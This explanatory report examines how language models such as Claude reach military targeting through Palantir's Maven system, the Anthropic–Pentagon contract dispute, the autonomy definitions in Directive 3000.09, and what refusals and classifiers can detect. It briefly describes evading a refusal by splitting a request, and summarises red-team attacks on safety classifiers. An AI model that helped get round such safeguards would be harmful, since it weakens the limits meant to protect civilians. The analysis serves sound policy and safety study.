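# Engineered and contractual safeguards on AI in military decision support and targeting

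## How an AI model's output reaches a weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations and choose targets. Since late 2024, some of that work in the United States has used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models take in text or images and produce text. The companies that build them have tried to restrict how military customers use them, through engineered and contractual safeguards. An engineered safeguard is a limit built into a system, so that a forbidden action fails when someone attempts it. A contractual safeguard is a limit that one party promises to respect. If that party breaks the promise, the other can, for example, end the contract or sue.

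Engineered and contractual safeguards on a language model are awkward to apply to targeting because the model does not fire weapons itself. It returns a paragraph, a table or a ranked list, and an acting system (separate software, a weapon or a military unit) does whatever follows. The model is usually part of a decision-support system, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. How far a limit on the model restrains a strike depends on the people and systems between the model's output and the strike.

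### From detection to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object considered for engagement or other action. A target can be a person, building or organisation, and calling it a target does not mean that anyone has approved an attack. Many strikes come from deliberate targeting, in which staff plan days ahead and schedule missions in an air tasking order. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for that schedule, and staff may have to complete it in minutes. The Air Force holds that the two differ in timing, not substance. It divides dynamic targeting into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), known colloquially in the military as the kill chain. The joint manual of the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) uses the same names for the steps.

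In the find step, sensors following a collection plan pick up something of interest, and staff nominate it for a closer look. In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the object and compare the data to establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough to permit an attack. In the track step, they follow the object. If they lose track of it, they may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

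Most of the checking happens in the target step. Staff decide what effect they want and match weapons and aircraft to it. They estimate collateral damage and check the target against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list of places that nobody may attack. Then they obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps, though staff can shorten it by working on it in parallel with the others. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. In the assess step, they compare the result with the intended effect and may recommend another attack.

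Different people hold the authority to engage, depending on the mission and the target. For a scheduled mission, the air component commander passes that authority to the crew. For a dynamic mission, the crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander must make the decision. "A human approves the strike" can therefore refer to several people acting at different times, each with a different view of the object.

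Many more people are involved before that approval. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with the no-strike lists. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff turns that into orders for units.

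### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the clearest public case of a language model being used in this process. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first for sorting drone footage. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest description of the system, but it draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so some of it is the vendor's account of its own product. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo ordered the transfer of oversight of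 the whole system to that office.

Maven puts data from many sources on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each candidate object, and analysts review the labels. A user can select a detection, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike assets. The user can compare these by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated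 targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

None of that requires a language model, and much of it is older than Claude. Palantir adds language models through a layer called its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool built on it lets users analyse documents they upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools, and a third lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Such a function can in principle pass a model's output to other software before anyone has read it. NDTV, summarising a report in Wired, describes a Palantir demonstration in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery and the analyst asks a chatbot questions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the geospatial agency, has said that language models can also take in thousands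 of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

Claude filled this role because Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Published accounts disagree on how close Claude comes to naming targets. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that in the war with Iran the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that lists "target identification" among the uses of Claude itself.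 Defense One, however, says Claude does not directly recommend targets, but synchronises other modules and models and gives the operator a simpler way to use them.

Some of the disagreement comes from loose wording. The Post's account and Klare's are about Maven with Claude inside it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, says only that Claude powers part of the US version. A statement by Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith also supports the description of Claude as an add-on. He said the Corps would keep using Maven without Claude, Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* for the defence publisher Janes. But "interface" and "recommendation" are not mutually exclusive. If an officer types a request for the most dangerous missile batteries in a district and the interface returns them in order, the officer has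 received a ranking, whichever module ranked them. The public record does not establish which module usually does the ranking.

An approved target can reach a weapon in a few steps. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. One representative gave the example of Palantir's software sending a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that a person remains in the loop and that the military decides, within the law, how much to automate. These are the company's descriptions of what its product can do, not evidence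 that US forces in Iran worked this way.

### Two hundred objects

In a hypothetical case, drones and satellites observe 200 objects in a district over one morning. Computer-vision software creates a record for each object with a number, probable type, coordinates and the time of the last sighting. An officer sends the records to a language model on a remote server and asks it to rank the objects by their importance to the enemy's air defences. This is a cloud deployment; in an edge deployment, the model runs on the vehicle or device that uses it. The model returns a list with object 117 at the top and a sentence of reasons for each entry. Separate mission-planning software works down the list, matches each object with an aircraft and a munition, and presents the matches to an officer for approval.

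The model's answer contains no commands, but the planning software allots aircraft in the order of the list, so object 190 may get no attention that day. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes chatbots that advise a decision-maker, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act. Any of these could produce an identical 200-object list. If someone removes the approval screen and lets the planning software send its pairs straight to aircraft, the model's answer stays the same, but the system as a whole goes from suggesting actions to executing them.

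Limits could be placed at eight points in this arrangement. At the first, a company trains the model to decline certain requests, and a response that declines is called a refusal. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the service's operator can block or flag some of them. The contract usually includes the company's usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do.

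| Place | Who controls it | What the controller can observe | A possible limit on the 200-object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The AI company | Test results before release; later use only if someone sends back data | The model declines to rank objects for attack |
| Classifier | Whoever runs the model service, company or government | The request and the answer | The classifier blocks text that resembles a target list |
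| Access to the model | The company, the cloud host or the agency that issues accounts | Accounts, connections, volume of use | The planning software gets no connection to the model |
| Application | The integrator (Palantir, for Maven) and the military office in charge | The data, the list and what each user does with it | Users can read the list and cannot export it |
| Human approval | The military command | What the screen shows, plus any other intelligence the officer has time to consult | An officer approves each object separately |
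| Weapon | The armed force and the manufacturer | Coordinates, sensor readings, arming state; seldom the origin of the nomination | The weapon stays locked without a valid approval |
| Contract | Both parties | For the company, only what the customer or the logs disclose | The customer promises that no strike follows from the list without human review |
| Law | Legislators, courts, military lawyers | Records, mostly after the event | An attack on a civilian object is unlawful, whoever ranked it |

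The contract and the law bind the people who control the other six places, which are the ones the data passes through. At the moment of a strike, the contract and the law have an effect only if one of those people acts on them.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a court filing in which the company argues that it has no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and no technical means or "kill switch" for controlling it. At an earlier hearing, S&P Global reports, a government lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that the company could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though it mentioned an audit still under way. Anthropic had a strong reason to make this argument, since a company that cannot reach its product cannot sabotage it. The same lack of visibility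 weakens its usage policy, because a company that cannot see the officer's request will not learn that the 200-object list went to planning software unless somebody tells it.

AI models keep changing, so a trained refusal that testers confirm in one version needs confirming again in the next. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that AI in three months would be totally different from today's, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Companies can also loosen trained limits for a particular customer. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for the Pentagon's unclassified work.

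### Limits on answers and limits on actions

A limit on a model's answer, such as a refusal or a classifier, acts on text when the model produces it. In the example, the decision to block is based on the officer's request, the 200 records and the draft ranking, none of which shows what the planning software will do next. A team deciding which objects to photograph again, or which to keep bombs away from, could send nearly the same request, so a block that stops the strike planners may stop those teams too. Once the text is out, anyone can paste it into another program. The officer could also split the request, asking first for the type of each object and then for the range of each type, and sort the result in a spreadsheet.

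A limit on an action applies later in the process and depends on different facts. The planning software can check whether object 117 has a valid approval, whether its coordinates are on the no-strike list, and whether the last sighting is ten minutes or ten hours old. A mechanism that prevents an action until a stated condition is met is called an interlock. It works the same way whether the nomination came from Claude, another model or a sergeant, but it cannot test whether the ranking was sound. If the computer-vision software labels a grain lorry a missile launcher, the model ranks it first because of that label, and a hurried officer approves it, the interlock's condition is met and the action can proceed.

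The two limits also belong to different owners, which is the harder problem for a company. Training belongs to the company, and the classifier and access controls may too. The planning software, the approval screen and the weapon belong to the armed force and its suppliers. A company that objects to a certain kind of strike therefore has engineered controls close to the model but depends on promises for the steps closer to the weapon.

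A limit on answers still has some value, because a force that relies on a single model loses time when that model refuses. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department was "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not simply turn on other models in its classified systems. He added that it would never be in that position again. If he is right, refusals will cause less delay as other models arrive on the same networks.

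Engineered and contractual safeguards can support each other. A contract can require the customer to leave a classifier running, or to build an interlock into planning software that the AI company will never see. Logs that the software records automatically can provide the evidence needed for a contractual remedy. If the company controls access, it can carry out a termination by switching the service off, without waiting for a court. Each combination still depends on someone who can see the breach and is willing to act on it.

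### The dispute of early 2026

The dispute that brought these questions to public attention was about contract wording. The phrases "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use" let the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In US policy, these are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

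- **July 2025.** The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The administration accepted the company's usage restrictions at that time, according to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, and Anthropic made the same point in the complaint it later filed in court.
- **January 2026.** A Pentagon strategy memorandum directed the department to write an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts within 180 days.
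- **The negotiations.** Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) to accept "all lawful purposes". A senior official said that Anthropic's two categories had wide grey areas and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. The official also claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a tone of disapproval, whether Claude had played a part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this. The Pentagon wanted the restrictions taken out of the existing contract as well, Fortune (2026) reported.
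- **27 February.** President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A deadline of 5:01 p.m. passed without agreement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then called the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours of Trump's order OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, relaying the New York Times and Axios, reports that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into its systems, with its models running only in the cloud. It was also to place its own engineers alongside government staff.
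- **28 February.** The United States and Israel began striking Iran. Central Command was still using Claude, since removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months.
- **4 March.** The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation as a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from covered procurement. Rosen notes that the government had historically applied the statute to vendors with ties to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, and never before to an American company. By 9 March Anthropic had sued.

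## Where decision support ends and autonomous targeting begins

Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons, which depends on how they are defined. The usual source for a definition in the United States is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in 2012 and whose latest public version is from January 2023. Its glossary has no entry for a "fully" autonomous weapon and instead sorts weapons by how much an operator has decided before the attack.

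### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The earlier definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" comes from the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" from the 2012 text's "human operator", but this changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which attack unless a person stops them and are designed so that the person can do so before the attack does unacceptable damage. People often call this arrangement a "human on the loop". With a "human in the loop", the weapon does not attack until a person approves.

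A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. According to the Department of Defense, such a weapon can automatically track and identify possible targets, cue them to operators, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance (the last stretch of steering onto the target), as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of targets. A machine that ranks objects and shows the ranking to an officer can therefore be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

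A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of target, such as a particular model of tank. An officer who approves an attack on six tanks on a ridge has selected a specific target group, but one who approves an attack on any tank of that model has not.

One of the two weak points in these definitions is the word "select". Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute some years before the 2023 revision, asked whether it meant "detect" or "select". The 2023 glossary only partly resolves her question by defining target selection as identifying a target or group for engagement. A model that puts object 117 at the top of a list of things worth attacking has arguably identified it for engagement, although the directive's treatment of cueing suggests otherwise.

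The other weak point is that the definitions mix capability with intent. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone whose software could pick its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon does not intend it to do so in any mode. Officials are supposed to document that intention before development and again before fielding, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in ways that go beyond it.

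### What the directive requires and what it exempts

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the glossary does not define it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article, Tan (2026) cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. Tan adds that it also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

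It is also mainly a standard for design and training. The weapon must allow operators to exercise judgment, and the armed services must certify that operators have trained to do so. The text does not require a person to approve each strike.

Many of the directive's more concrete requirements concern testing. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources. Changes made after initial operational testing require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the directive applied to a language model that its supplier replaces every few months, each replacement would need these tests.

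Autonomous weapons usually need a senior review as well. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

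The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
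- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for language models. Software that only ranks 200 objects appears not to be a weapon system, so none of these tests or approvals would apply to it.

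According to Lawfare, the directive neither prohibits nor allows any specific type of system, but sets out which ones need extra scrutiny. People have often mistaken it for a ban. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, recalled in War on the Rocks in 2025 that many people inside the department thought the rules prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a basement full of killer robots. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the extra scrutiny is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

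### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive had last been updated in January 2023 when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March. On 5 June, President Trump ordered another update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by early October, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

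In April, the Pentagon added a chapter on the future of targeting to its joint targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes how the chapter contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also raises the possibility that fast-moving wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the chapter, since the official was describing current practice. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical.

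Other evidence points towards more autonomy. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the rejection of Anthropic's exceptions as already a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

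### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this definition and the Pentagon's as variations of the same view, which it notes is broad enough to cover mundane systems that have existed for decades. According to Sari (2026), armed forces have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and places.

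In its 2021 position, the ICRC explained that a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The Pentagon's test depends on who selected the target, while the ICRC's explanation also considers what the user knew about it, which helps with hard cases.

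The ICRC and the United States differ more on policy than on definitions. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that the United States has resisted fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations.

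The ICRC holds that decision-support software may help people decide but should not replace them. The law of war requires judgments, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and the ICRC holds that people must make them. A commander who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them would therefore be acting against the ICRC's advice, even if no autonomous weapon is used.

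### One list, four arrangements

Suppose the language model has ranked the 200 objects from the earlier example, with object 117 at the top, and each entry has a score between 0 and 1. The list could lead to an attack in at least four ways.

| What happens to the list | What a person decides | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the ICRC's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer studies each entry | Whether to attack object 117, then the next object, and so on | Semi-autonomous at most | Not autonomous |
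| An officer approves the whole list at once | Whether to attack all 200 | Semi-autonomous on a literal reading; the judgment standard is in doubt | Not autonomous on a literal reading; conflicts with the ICRC's view of decision support |
| Software accepts any entry above 0.8 and sends an armed drone | The threshold | Autonomous, if the software counts as part of the weapon system | Autonomous, if the software counts as part of the weapon |
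| An officer approves a category and an area, and a weapon later picks the object | "Missile launchers in the eastern valley, for the next six hours" | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The model can produce the same list, with identical wording and scores, in every row. Even when a weapon later picks the object itself, the officer may have used the list to write the authorisation, for example after noticing that the top entries were mostly missile launchers in one valley.

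Approving the whole list is a harder case than the table suggests. The officer can claim to have selected 200 individual targets with one click, because each entry has its own number and coordinates and the definition sets no minimum time for each. That claim holds even if the list is not a specific target group, which it may not be, since 200 objects scattered over a district do not look much like a formation of tanks. A stronger objection is that she may not have met the requirement for appropriate human judgment, which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. She might meet it if other staff had already examined the entries, but if nobody had, it is hard to say what judgment anyone exercised over any given entry. The Pentagon could answer that the requirement concerns what the weapon's design allows, and that the design allowed her to read the list.

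The score threshold makes it unclear where the weapon system begins. If the planning software and the armed drone form one system, that system selects and engages targets without an operator. If the drone is considered alone, it only flies to coordinates that something else supplied, and the planning software can be treated as ordinary software outside the directive. There is only a weak argument that the officer who chose 0.8 thereby selected the targets, because "anything above 0.8" describes a general class of objects rather than a specific target group.

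The result changes again if the aircraft is crewed. A pilot who confirms the engagement and releases the missile is an operator who has intervened, so the arrangement has a human in the loop even if the pilot knows nothing about object 117 except its coordinates.

A weapon sent to attack missile launchers in a valley is autonomous whatever the valley's size, because "missile launchers" is still a class of target. Limits on time and place do help the weapon meet the directive's other requirements. If the officer can watch and call off the attack, the weapon becomes operator-supervised, but it is still a type of autonomous weapon. It would also need senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, would not count as autonomous if it were only waiting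 for the right moment to hit a target that a person had already designated.

An attack can also shift from one category towards another while it is under way. In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The commander selected a specific group, but the swarm would now have to search for individual tanks and judge which ones belonged to that group. Tan writes that this would arguably break the link with the original human judgment, and that the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may continue.

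### Whether to update or widen the definition

Tan concludes that the Pentagon should update its definitions but does not need to overhaul them. The new text should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be, and where the policy places AI agents that gather data, propose courses of action and carry out plans in several steps. Tan's broader reason for the update is that companies, legislators and foreign governments cannot negotiate limits if they mean different things by the same words.

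Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They argue that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although target selection is moving into the software that commands them. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This would settle the score-threshold case, because nobody could avoid the label by considering only the drone. Bondar and Mande want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now rather than show restraint, and they believe that Russia is already learning from combat use.

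Their proposal is too broad in one respect. They write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which is much wider than their own definition. A language model that ranks objects for a careful officer might qualify, and so might a program that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. If every such tool needed the same review, the armed forces would either abandon most of them or treat the review as a formality.

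The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Tan also expects autonomy to spread across networks of connected systems and accepts that this strains a policy built around individual weapons. For language models, Bondar and Mande have identified the more important gap. A tighter definition of a target group would help with the scattered tanks, but it would not help if the directive did not cover the software that chose the targets.

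### Whether a model can be autonomous by itself

The four arrangements suggest that "autonomous" describes the whole combination of model, software, people and weapon. All four start from the same list, yet a literal reader would not call two of them autonomous and probably would call the other two autonomous. Tan likewise treats autonomy as partly a policy choice, and the directive allows for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A company that promises to keep its model out of autonomous weapons is therefore making a promise about software and procedures that other people control.

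Some models do work that is autonomous by design. In terminal guidance, a model inside a missile can turn camera images into steering corrections many times a second, too fast for a person to check each one. The engineers know this before launch, and an approval screen further up the chain will not change it.

Whether a guided missile counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who chose its target. The Department of Defense allows terminal guidance in semi-autonomous weapons as long as an operator chose the target. If engineers put the same guidance model into a munition that searches a valley for any launcher, the weapon is autonomous.

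Suppliers know more about some uses than others. A company that agrees to build a model for steering missiles knows that no person will review the individual outputs, while a company that supplies a ranked list cannot tell from the list whether anyone will review each entry.

### Human oversight and human responsibility

Because the term "autonomous" is hard to apply, a company or government may prefer to promise "human oversight" or "human responsibility for the use of force". These promises commit people to different things. Oversight requires a person to watch a system, understand it well enough to notice a problem, and be able to stop it. Responsibility means that someone answers for the result, whether or not that person knew about the specific target before the attack.

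A commander can be responsible in all four arrangements. Even the officer who set the score threshold at 0.8 can answer for that choice. A contract that required only human responsibility would therefore permit all four. A contract that required human oversight might forbid the score threshold if nobody was watching, but it could allow the same software once someone sat in front of it with a stop button.

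There is still a good case for the language of responsibility. Armed forces can enforce responsibility through their existing chain of command, and an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to check the target. This language also suits weapons that defend a ship against incoming missiles, when nobody has time to approve each shot. According to the Lieber Institute, the American position is that people retain full responsibility for lethal decisions and AI may recommend targets. But the same account says that AI should never replace the informed human judgment required before anyone authorises force. Without that second condition, responsibility mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Even then it can be hard to assign. In the case of the scattered tanks, Tan finds it unclear whether command responsibility would extend to the commander who approved the original target.

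The term "oversight" is broad enough to include the human monitoring in the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, even though the AI takes the first step. The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A commander could meet that definition by fixing the software after a bad strike. The memorandum also holds commanders responsible and accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern civil liberties and privacy, and it does not mention the choice of targets.

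More specific wording avoids some of this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a proposal for "mindful" control, in which the weapon's interface could make the user check other sources for civilians near the target before approving an autonomous attack. Such a rule specifies an action that a person must take before the attack, and an inspector could later find out whether anyone took it. It would not guarantee a careful check, since people can fall into accepting whatever a machine recommends. If the parties to a contract want an officer to study each of the 200 entries, the contract needs to state that each object requires its own approval, who gives it, and what that person must examine first.

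## What refusals and classifiers can detect

A contract can require an officer to approve each of the 200 objects separately. An AI company might also want its model to refuse to rank them, or a classifier to block the request, when nobody will check the ranking. Either safeguard would have to determine whether anyone will review the list using only the text it receives.

### How the two safeguards work

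A language model learns to refuse requests through training, rather than by checking each one against a list of forbidden topics. Its developers train it on many requests paired with better and worse responses, and for some requests the better response is to decline. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to decline similar requests. Whether the model refuses is therefore a matter of probability and depends on the request's wording and context. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The subject of the request was apparently enough to trigger the refusal, regardless of who would read the answer.

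A classifier gives each text a score, and the service blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway through. An exchange classifier checks the request and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. The operator can replace or remove a classifier without retraining the main model, whereas a trained refusal is part of the model and is copied with it.

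At any threshold, a classifier can miss forbidden requests or flag permitted ones. The true-positive rate is the share of forbidden requests that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

### Harms visible in the text

Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous because anyone who has them can try to use them. A filter can detect them from their content, without information about the reader. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers for this kind of harm. The developers write a set of rules about content, called a "constitution", and train the classifiers on artificial examples generated from it.

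*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version with two stages. The first stage takes little compute and checks all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the same kind of reading with a separate language model. The first stage can be oversensitive because it only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them.

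Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past this system. No single attack got it to answer all eight of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model would. When the team ran the system alongside Anthropic's live service, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%.

All the authors work at Anthropic, so these are a company's measurements of its own product. They also report that an earlier two-stage version held up against the testers in the company's bounty programme, but that experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Even so, the results show that a classifier can make weapons instructions much harder to obtain while rarely interfering with other users.

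### Harms that depend on what happens next

The 200-object list differs from the weapons instructions because the same request and answer could serve either an officer who studies every entry or a program that sends a drone at anything scoring above 0.8. Other military requests fall between these two cases.

| Request | What decides whether it is acceptable | Does the text show it? |
|---|---|---|
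| Instructions for making a nerve agent | The content of the answer | Yes |
| A plan to bomb a hospital that is treating patients | Mostly the content, since the law allows few exceptions | Usually, if the request describes the building honestly |
| A ranking of 200 objects for attack | Whether a person reviews each object before a strike | No |
| A search for patterns in a large set of phone records | Whose records they are and how the government got them | Sometimes |
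| A task in which the model can itself send orders to aircraft | Whether a person approves each order | Partly, because the text describes the tools the model can use |

Anthropic's good results on weapons instructions do not carry over to the target list, partly because of how the company measured them. Cunningham and colleagues graded each answer against a rubric of harmful details and compared it with what an unprotected model would have written. Such a rubric could not distinguish an unreviewed target list from a reviewed one, because both contain the same details. Training a classifier has the same problem, because it requires exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, and here two identical exchanges would need opposite labels.

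The low rate of false alarms among Anthropic's ordinary customers would not carry over to a targeting cell. Few of those customers have any reason to discuss nerve agents, so a filter that reacts to the subject interrupts few of them. Almost every request in a targeting cell concerns an attack, so a filter that reacted to attacks would block most of the cell's work.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in a memo to more than 2,000 employees on 27 February, hours after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March. As quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, his technical argument has four premises:

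1. Whether a use is acceptable depends on facts about the world, such as whether there is a human in the loop, whether data comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether customers consented to its use.
2. A model has only the text and data that reach it.
3. That material often leaves out the deciding facts, or misstates them.
4. Refusals are unreliable in any case, and users often get round them deliberately.

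Amodei concluded that safeguards of this kind have some effect, but that in military applications they are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

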